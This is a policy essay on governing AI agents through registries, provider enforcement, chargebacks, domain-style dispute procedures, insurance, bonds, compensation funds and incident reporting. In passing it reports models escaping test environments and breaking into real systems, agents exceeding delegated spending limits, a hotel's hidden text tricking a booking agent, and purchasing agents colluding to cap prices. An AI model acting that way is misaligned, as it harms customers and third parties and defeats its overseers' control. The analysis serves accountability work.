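The Legal Entity Identifier system, whose company codes could help to trace an agent's operator, divides the work differently. Private issuers compete for customers and check each company's details against official registers. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) can withdraw an issuer's accreditation, and a committee of public authorities from dozens of countries oversees GLEIF.

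Companies buy the codes largely because the law requires them to. Since 2018, for example, investment firms in the EU have had to obtain a client company's code before trading on its behalf. Many companies let their codes lapse when no rule requires renewal, so a voluntary registry for agents might soon be full of outdated entries.

| Condition | Web certificates | Company codes | Agents today |
|---|---|---|---|
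| Few gatekeepers | Four browser makers | Financial regulators | Nobody covers most services |
| Visible breaches | Public logs | Public database that anyone can challenge | No common log of agents' credentials |
| Credible exclusion | Browsers warn visitors away | No code, no trade | Many services admit agents without credentials |
| Replaceable issuers | Sites can switch authority | Companies can switch issuer | Services have not agreed on which issuers to accept |

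Public officials are more accountable to the companies they exclude than Google is, but they usually act more slowly. Agents currently have neither kind of supervisor. The candidates for the job differ mainly in what they could deny an agent that breaks the rules.

### Registration by the state

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) compares agents with corporations. A public register lists who accepts legal papers for a company and where, so someone who sues the company does not have to track down its shareholders. Hadfield wants the law to require similar registration for autonomous agents, so that anyone harmed by one can find a person or company to sue.

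A state could enforce registration without searching for unregistered agents by requiring anyone who does business with an agent to check that it is registered. A booking service, for example, would break the law if it accepted an unregistered agent's order. Revoking an agent's registration would then be an "off-switch", because law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with the agent wherever its server was. Hadfield considers a public register necessary because a private one can govern only its own members and the parties to a transaction.

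Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a lighter version from a workshop in August. A private registry would give each agent a pseudonymous identifier, like a licence plate. The booking service could see that someone was accountable for the agent, and could learn their name through a legal process if the agent caused harm. Services would decide how much to check, and the system would not need a new law or agency.

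This version protects privacy better and could start sooner, but it gives up most of the registry's power to shut off an agent. If checking is optional, a careless service can keep accepting an agent after the registry has cancelled its identifier. The two proposals could work as stages, with a voluntary registry first and a later law requiring services to check it before they allow risky actions. Hadfield and colleagues already suggest stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts or rent AI chips.

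Estonia is planning a small public register. In June it announced ID numbers for agents so that people would not have to hand over their entire digital identity (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). The draft plan would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, according to *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026). The government first planned to let people and companies register several agents each, but has limited the first stage to one agent per individual. Experts have warned that even this could create security risks and fail to meet the plan's goals.

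Estonia is only extending its existing system for identity and delegated authority, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), which responds to reports in some newspapers that the country was giving legal rights to bots. That is a good answer to the fear of robot citizens, but the first stage would not help with the trip to Brazil, because companies run all three agents and cannot yet register any.

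Governments may also lack the capacity to run a system for identifying agents beyond their own agencies. Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, said in August that the US government did not yet have a unified system even across its own agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The biggest gap is the self-hosted agent, which runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer, because the owner can choose not to register it. A duty to check registrations works only if the service knows it is dealing with an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers, points out that some agents use the customer's own browser and look exactly like the customer. Loosemore therefore recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a fresh confirmation, which work whether a person or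 an agent is acting.

Supporters of registration can reply that when an agent uses its owner's account, the service at least has a customer to pursue. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes three levels of registration and would reward operators who register above the most basic level with legal protections such as limited liability. These protections might persuade honest hobbyists as well as companies to register, but overly generous ones could let operators avoid paying for harm. Hadfield and colleagues raise a similar worry about making agents legal persons.

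Compulsory registration also lets the state exclude people deliberately, for example by denying a credential to a dissident's agent. It can exclude people by accident too, if registering costs more than a hobbyist can afford. A low fee and an independent appeal would reduce accidental exclusion much more than deliberate exclusion.

### Companies that supply models, servers and network protection

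A model company can stop an agent by closing the operator's account, and a cloud company can shut down the server on which the agent runs. Neither needs a court order or an international agreement to do so. Their tools are also improving. The chipmaker Nvidia sells a platform that confines each agent to an isolated space and, as Blycha and colleagues note, can quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

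These companies could act within minutes if the booking service reported the start-up's agent, but they would often be poor judges. Closing the start-up's account would stop its agents for every other traveller, and the company would have to decide whether a copied budget justified that. These companies also have commercial reasons to be lenient with large customers and strict with competitors. OpenAI had another conflict of interest in the Hugging Face break-in, because it supplied the model and its own agents misbehaved.

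Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can avoid both kinds of company. Defenders of this approach can answer that a large fleet of agents needs more computing power than most people own, so checks on those who rent AI chips would reach the most dangerous operators. This argument is reasonable for mass attacks but much weaker for ordinary fraud, which one agent on one computer can commit.

Companies that protect websites from unwanted traffic could enforce rules on some self-hosted agents. Cloudflare, for example, handles traffic between visitors and a large number of websites, and one of its engineers co-wrote the proposal for signed agent requests. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Cloudflare reported in July that more than half of internet traffic no longer came from humans. Such a company could refuse credentials from a careless issuer on behalf of all its customers, whichever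 model the agent used.

This is the closest equivalent to a browser maker's power, and it carries a similar danger that a few companies could decide which agents may use much of the web. An unknown hobbyist's agent might fail their tests without doing anything wrong. An agent that successfully imitates a person would still get through.

### Foundations that look after protocols

The foundations behind MCP and A2A could write common rules for issuers, as the CA/Browser Forum does for certificate authorities. They could also publish a list of approved issuers and let services decide whether to follow it.

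But anyone, including a home user, can use the protocols without joining the foundations, so the foundations have little leverage unless someone else refuses service to rule-breakers. The companies that pay for the foundations would also be bound by the rules, so they might favour rules that large companies can meet easily and small competitors cannot. Defenders can point out that the certificate forum has the same weakness and still produces useful rules, because browser makers enforce them.

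A foundation that controls a registry has more power. In June ClawHub removed 23 skills that outsiders had published under official-looking names, two days after a security company reported them, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an automatically written news brief. ClawHub also tightened its naming rules and opened a channel for disputes over names. It could act quickly in this small case because it controls its own listings.

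### Registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Google and Coinbase published it in August 2025. According to *Registering the Machine*, an article in favour of compulsory registration, the standard has three registries. The identity registry gives an agent a number and a link to its description. Customers publish ratings in the reputation registry, and outside checkers publish test results in the validation registry.

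The traveller's first agent could use these registries to look up a room agent it had not dealt with before, without any company's permission. No government or competitor could quietly delete the room agent's entry. Someone running a self-hosted agent can register as easily as a company can, which makes these registries the least exclusive of the candidates.

The same openness makes enforcement difficult. Registration does not require a legal name, so the traveller might find a long history of bad ratings and still have nobody to sue. Good ratings may come from a Sybil attack. The identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a fraudster could buy one with a good reputation. Nobody has the authority to cancel an identity, so an agent is excluded only if enough services read its ratings and refuse it.

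Defenders reply that a service can ignore ratings from strangers and rely on checkers who lose a deposit if they approve a bad agent. This helps, but the service still has to decide which checkers to trust, which is the original trust-anchor problem. Large holders of the currency or popular checkers could also gain the influence that the design was meant to keep from companies.

*Registering the Machine* argues that ERC-8004 removes any technical barrier to compulsory registration. ERC-8004 does show that software can maintain a shared list of agents, but checking that the entries are true is a separate task. In the company-code system, that task requires accredited issuers, official registers and annual renewals. Werbach would combine the shared list with such checks by putting legal registration on a blockchain, so that a public authority could give the entries legal effect.

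### Dividing the job

Several institutions could share this work. Website certificates are already handled this way: browser makers do not issue most of them, and the forum that writes the rules does not enforce them. For companies that run agents, existing institutions could provide a workable division. Company-code issuers would check who the operator is, a foundation would write the rules for credentials, and public logs would record every credential issued. Large booking platforms and network-protection companies would refuse credentials from issuers that broke the rules.

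Those large services would have to be the first to demand credentials. If only one did, operators could take their agents and their business elsewhere, but few travel agents could stay away if the five largest platforms agreed to do it. Competition authorities might object to such an agreement, which is one reason for a government to set the requirement itself, at least for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

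This division would leave out people who run agents at home, and it probably should, because most of them have no company to register. Low spending limits and fresh confirmations would still reduce the damage their agents could do in any one place.

Joint exclusion would be a severe penalty for the operators it reached. If the start-up lost its credential because an auditor misread a log, its agents would stop working on every large platform at once. ClawHub currently asks publishers whose skills it has wrongly flagged to email the team that runs the scans. That may be enough for a free skill, but a company that could lose its whole business would need someone independent to hear its case.

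## Who would settle disputes, pay for harm and speak for those affected?

The start-up needs an independent hearing if the large platforms exclude it by mistake, and the traveller needs somebody to decide who owes the extra 300 euros. Card networks and domain-name companies already settle many cross-border disputes out of court.

### Reversing a card payment

In a chargeback, the bank that issued a customer's card takes back a payment from the merchant. Visa, Mastercard and the other networks each have their own rules, but the process is roughly as follows:

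1. The customer tells the bank which charge is wrong and why.
2. The bank files a dispute under one of the network's listed reasons, usually within 120 days.
3. The network returns the money through the merchant's bank, which collects it from the merchant.
4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence, such as a signed order or a delivery record.
5. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides, and the losing side pays a fee that can exceed the disputed amount.

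When a card payment between Germany and Brazil is disputed, the card network can enforce a decision without going to court in either country, because both banks have contracts with it and settle their payments through it. Merchants with too many disputes pay penalties and may lose the right to take cards.

Visa sorts disputes into four groups: fraud, missing approval from the card issuer, processing errors, and consumer complaints such as goods that never arrived. The overspending doesn't fit any of them well. The traveller let the agents use the card, the issuer approved both payments, the booking service charged the agreed prices, and the room exists. The booking service could also show that the room agent presented permission to spend up to 1,000 euros.

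Even if the traveller won, the booking service would lose the money, although the start-up's agent copied the limit. A chargeback would make the start-up pay only if it had sold the trip itself and charged the card. The traveller could then argue that the start-up had promised a trip for 1,000 euros and delivered something else.

### Purchases made by agents

Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference in November. Under the official interpretation of the federal rules for US debit cards, customers who give someone their card and permission to use it are liable if that person exceeds the permission, until they tell the bank to stop the payments. A court would have to decide whether the same rule applies to an AI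 agent. US credit card law also lets customers dispute charges for goods that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The traveller in Germany could demand a refund from the bank for a payment made without consent, but it is unclear whether someone who agreed to spend 1,000 euros consented to the order that brought the total to 1,300.

*Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) calls the legal protections "murky", and the card networks have not made them much clearer. In September, Mastercard launched a virtual card that people can give to an agent, with limits on how much it spends and where. Mastercard told Fortune that customers would have the same protections as in an ordinary card purchase, and that Verifiable Intent, its record of what the customer authorised, could serve as evidence in disputes. But *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, when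 asked, Mastercard did not say who would be responsible for a purchase outside the customer's instructions. Applying the same protections would not settle this, because today's rules have no clear remedy when someone the customer trusted with the card overspends.

The record would still help, since a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. It would also help merchants, who already complain about "friendly fraud", in which customers dispute purchases they really made. Those customers could easily blame an agent.

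PYMNTS also reports that a New York enforcement attorney thinks AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This would put the cost on a company that can fix the software. The rule works well when the customer set a written limit of 1,000 euros, but it is harder to apply when the customer asked for "somewhere nice, not too expensive".

None of this covers agents that pay without a card. Ruan describes x402, a protocol for small payments between agents, which Coinbase, Visa and Stripe support. How soon a payment becomes final depends on the blockchain, but once it is final, no issuing bank can reverse it.

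### Contested domain names

Domain names show how a private procedure can decide disputes about something other than money. In 1999 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names, adopted the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy. Anyone who registers a .com address accepts it as part of the contract. A company that wants to take an address from its holder must prove three things:

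- The address is identical or confusingly similar to the company's trademark.
- The holder has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it.
- The holder registered the address in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

One or three panellists decide each case from written statements and documents, normally within about two months. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest provider, receives more than 6,000 cases a year and charges $1,500 for a simple case. If the company wins, the registrar, which manages the address for its holder, transfers or cancels the address after ten business days unless the holder has gone to court.

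| | Chargeback | Domain-name procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Whether a charge fits one of the listed reasons | Whether someone took a name in bad faith |
| Usual evidence | Orders, receipts and delivery records | Written statements and documents |
| Who enforces it | The card network | The registrar |
| Remedy | The customer gets the money back | The company gets the name, but no damages |
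| Use to the traveller | Doubtful, because overspending is not a listed reason | None directly, because the fee exceeds the loss |

An agent registry could copy the second procedure. Operators would agree to it when they got a credential, and a complainant would have to prove, for example, that an operator's agent had passed on more spending authority than it received. A panellist would read the delegation records and could suspend the credential. A booking service that had seen the start-up's agent copy budgets fifty times could use this procedure to complain. The same panellists could hear appeals from operators that lost their credentials because of an auditor's mistake.

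The procedure would need protection against bias, because complainants choose the provider and providers compete for cases. The legal scholar Michael Geist found in 2001 that complainants won about 83 percent of cases with one panellist and 60 percent of those with three. Part of the difference is probably because the holder never replied in many of the one-panellist cases. Still, a registry could remove providers' incentive to favour complainants by assigning cases at random.

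Both systems work because someone controls something the losing side wants to keep. The EU's online platform for consumer disputes had no such leverage. It forwarded complaints to mediators only if the trader agreed, which happened in about 200 cases a year by the EU's own count. The platform closed in July 2025.

### Insurance

A ruling in the traveller's favour doesn't help if the start-up can't pay. Liability insurance solves this if the policy covers what the agent did. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI.

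Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected, for instance because a chatbot's accuracy has dropped since the insurer assessed it. Such a policy might not help with the trip, because the start-up's agent may have copied budgets from the first day.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for agents to a certificate based on its own standard, AIUC-1. Auditors check an operator's safeguards and testers attack its agents, repeating the tests at least every three months. An insurer that certifies careless operators has to pay the resulting claims, so it has an incentive to be strict, which the privacy certifier TRUSTe lacked. This incentive exists only if the certifier bears some of the losses itself.

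Insurers are cautious partly because many agents run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a 50,000-euro claim. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, totalling 5 million euros, and the total will seldom be far from that. If one flaw in a shared model makes all the agents fail together, with the same 1 percent probability, the average is still 5 million euros a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and 500 million euros about once a century. A small insurer could not survive that payout, so it would limit the cover or exclude the risk.

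### Bonds

A bond is money that an operator deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. Suppose the room agent's operator can secretly steer travellers to overpriced rooms that earn it a higher commission. If it keeps its gain G even when caught, and p is the chance of being caught and losing the bond B, cheating costs it p × B on average. The bond therefore deters an operator that cares only about money if

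p × B > G.

| Bond | Chance of being caught | Average penalty | Gain from cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 euros | 10% | 1,000 euros | 2,000 euros | Yes |
| 10,000 euros | 25% | 2,500 euros | 2,000 euros | No |
| 25,000 euros | 10% | 2,500 euros | 2,000 euros | No |
| 10,000 euros | 25% | 2,500 euros | 20,000 euros | Yes |

Better audit trails and larger bonds can therefore partly replace each other. A fixed bond is weak when software can repeat the same trick on ten times as many travellers, as in the last row. At a 25 percent chance of detection, the bond would then have to exceed 80,000 euros, so it should grow with the operator's business.

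Even a bond large enough to deter cheating may be too small to compensate the victims. If 100 travellers each lost 300 euros, a 10,000-euro bond would pay them 100 euros each. The bond would also do less to prevent honest mistakes, since the start-up gained nothing by copying the budget. A hobbyist who could not afford the deposit would have to pay a bonding company or stay out.

### Industry funds

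A fund can pay when nobody can find the operator or the operator has no money. In Germany, car insurers jointly finance such a fund for people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. For accidents involving foreign cars, insurers in more than 40 countries cooperate through the Green Card system. An office in the country of the accident handles the claim and recovers the money from the driver's insurer abroad, so the victim doesn't have to deal with a foreign insurer. An equivalent for agents would let the traveller claim in Germany, and the fund would then pursue the start-up in Singapore.

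Germany also has a fund for package holidays. When the tour operator Thomas Cook collapsed in 2019, its German business had insurance capped at 110 million euros, far less than customers lost, and the government paid much of the rest. Tour operators now pay into the fund, which refunded FTI's customers after that company failed in 2024. The fund covers only insolvency, so it would not pay for a solvent start-up's mistake.

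A fund to cover losses caused by agents could charge a small fee on each order. If one order in 1,000 caused an otherwise unpaid loss of 300 euros, the fee would have to be 30 cents plus running costs. Careful operators would partly pay for careless ones unless operators whose agents caused more claims paid a higher fee. Card networks or large booking platforms could collect the fee most easily, but purchases made outside them would then have no cover.

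### Telling the victims

People can claim compensation only for harm they know about. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that in summer 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes.

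Three US agencies responded in October with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It covers "super intelligence" agents, the US government's preferred term for highly capable AI agents. Companies that train or test such agents are its main audience, though the agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

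| Stage | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit agents' access, and train staff to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Confirm that the agents are contained before restarting them |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify government and inform the public |

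Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion article for TechRadar, objects that the playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The playbook's second practice does include a channel through which outsiders can report incidents, and its eighth is to coordinate with affected parties. The objection is much stronger about victims' rights. The practices are voluntary, so an organisation that an agent has broken into cannot use them to demand a warning, see the evidence or recover its costs. A reporting channel also helps only victims who have noticed the break-in, and in the Medicare case the developer found out first.

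The definition of an incident used by NIST, NSA and CISA also leaves out some victims. It includes unauthorised financial transactions, but it covers only significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and the agencies count an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. If a hotel hid text on its web page that tricked the room agent into booking the most expensive suite, the deception would not count as an incident of this kind, although the traveller would lose as much money as if the agent had booked the suite without any instruction.

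Mandatory reporting rules often require incidents to be reported to governments rather than to victims. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A 2022 US law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to the government, but Poireault (2026), in *US*, described key details as still uncertain in late September. That law requires the attacked organisation to report, and does not oblige an AI developer to warn anyone.

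Data protection law is a better model. A company in the EU must inform people directly if a data breach is likely to put them at high risk. A similar duty for agents could require operators to tell customers about any unauthorised spending above a set amount. The threshold would matter, because people notified of every small error would soon stop reading the notices.

Mengesha (2026) argues that work on responding to AI incidents is underfunded because a company that does it bears the cost while everyone shares the benefits, which gives companies little reason to do it voluntarily. Some official guidance looks at harm from the operator's side. For example, Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) lists losses from agents' automated transactions among the threats to the organisation that uses AI. Differences between countries also leave gaps in how they assess and share risks, according to *When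 should an AI incident trigger an international response*.

People who never dealt with an agent are the hardest to notify when it affects them. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) gives the example of purchasing agents for several buyers agreeing to cap the price they pay suppliers. Each supplier would see only that the offers were low. A competition authority, or the operator of an incident database that accepts reports from outsiders, would have to compare complaints from many suppliers to discover the agreement.

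### Who takes part in writing the standards?

Those suppliers have no obvious representative in the bodies that write agent protocols. At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP, had eight members in its highest-paying class, all headquartered in the United States. A2A's first steering committee had seven American companies and one German company, SAP. Google, Microsoft and Amazon were in both groups.

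The IETF is more open, because anyone can join its mailing lists for free and attend meetings online. But a consumer group with three policy staff probably can't spare anyone to follow dozens of drafts.

Public consultations take less time. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) answered NIST's questions about agent security on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks. In May 2026, a NIST workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and other communities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks. Bystanders are not among the groups named in that task. People who take part in consultations also respond to questions that others have chosen, and NIST decides what to do with the answers.

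The EU funds ANEC, a consumer organisation, to take part in the technical committees of its formal standards bodies, including the one writing standards for the AI Act. ANEC can comment but has no vote. Funding one organisation also doesn't balance a committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the AI committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten from civil society.

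Poorer countries are often absent from AI governance. A UN advisory body compared seven prominent international initiatives in 2024 and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of them. Those initiatives mainly concerned principles and treaties, so the figure is weak evidence of who writes protocols. But a country without enough officials to attend negotiations is unlikely to have many engineers to send to the IETF.

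Engineers could fairly reply that most protocol questions are technical, and that a consumer advocate has little to add on how to format a token. Representation matters more for choices such as who pays for an unauthorised purchase or how long a customer has to complain. Foundations could fund consumer and disability groups, and experts from poorer countries, to review drafts that affect these choices. The reviewers would need a right to a written answer, or the engineers could ignore them.

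### Are courts and regulators enough?

Defenders of existing institutions have a good case. Courts are independent of the platforms and card networks, hear both sides, and can order compensation. They can also handle small claims: the tribunal that ruled against Air Canada over its chatbot operates mostly online and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including costs. Private systems also depend on public law. Banks refund many disputed payments because consumer law requires it, and someone who loses a domain-name case can still go to court.

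Frequent small harms are harder, but not impossible, to remedy. Suppose an operator's agents overcharge 50,000 travellers by 6 euros each. A traveller is unlikely to sue over 6 euros, but their combined loss is 300,000 euros. A regulator could investigate, and in Germany an approved consumer organisation can sue on behalf of at least 50 people with similar claims. These institutions might well suffice if there is enough evidence and the operator is in Germany.

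These remedies become much weaker if the operator is in Singapore and has no property in Germany. The EU's simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to 5,000 euros does not bind Singapore's courts. A German regulator could ask its counterpart there for help, but officials with limited staff may deal with larger cases before 6-euro overcharges. A card network already connects the banks on both sides, so it could return the money in weeks, but only if its rules covered that kind of overcharge.

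Legislators could therefore require networks and large platforms that let agents buy things to offer a remedy when an agent exceeds a recorded limit. The traveller would show the signed limit of 1,000 euros and the two orders, and get 300 euros back. The network would recover the money from the start-up's bond or insurer, and either side could still go to court. This would not help the rejected loan applicants or the squeezed suppliers, who have no payment to reverse and would still depend on a regulator that can demand records from companies they have never dealt with.
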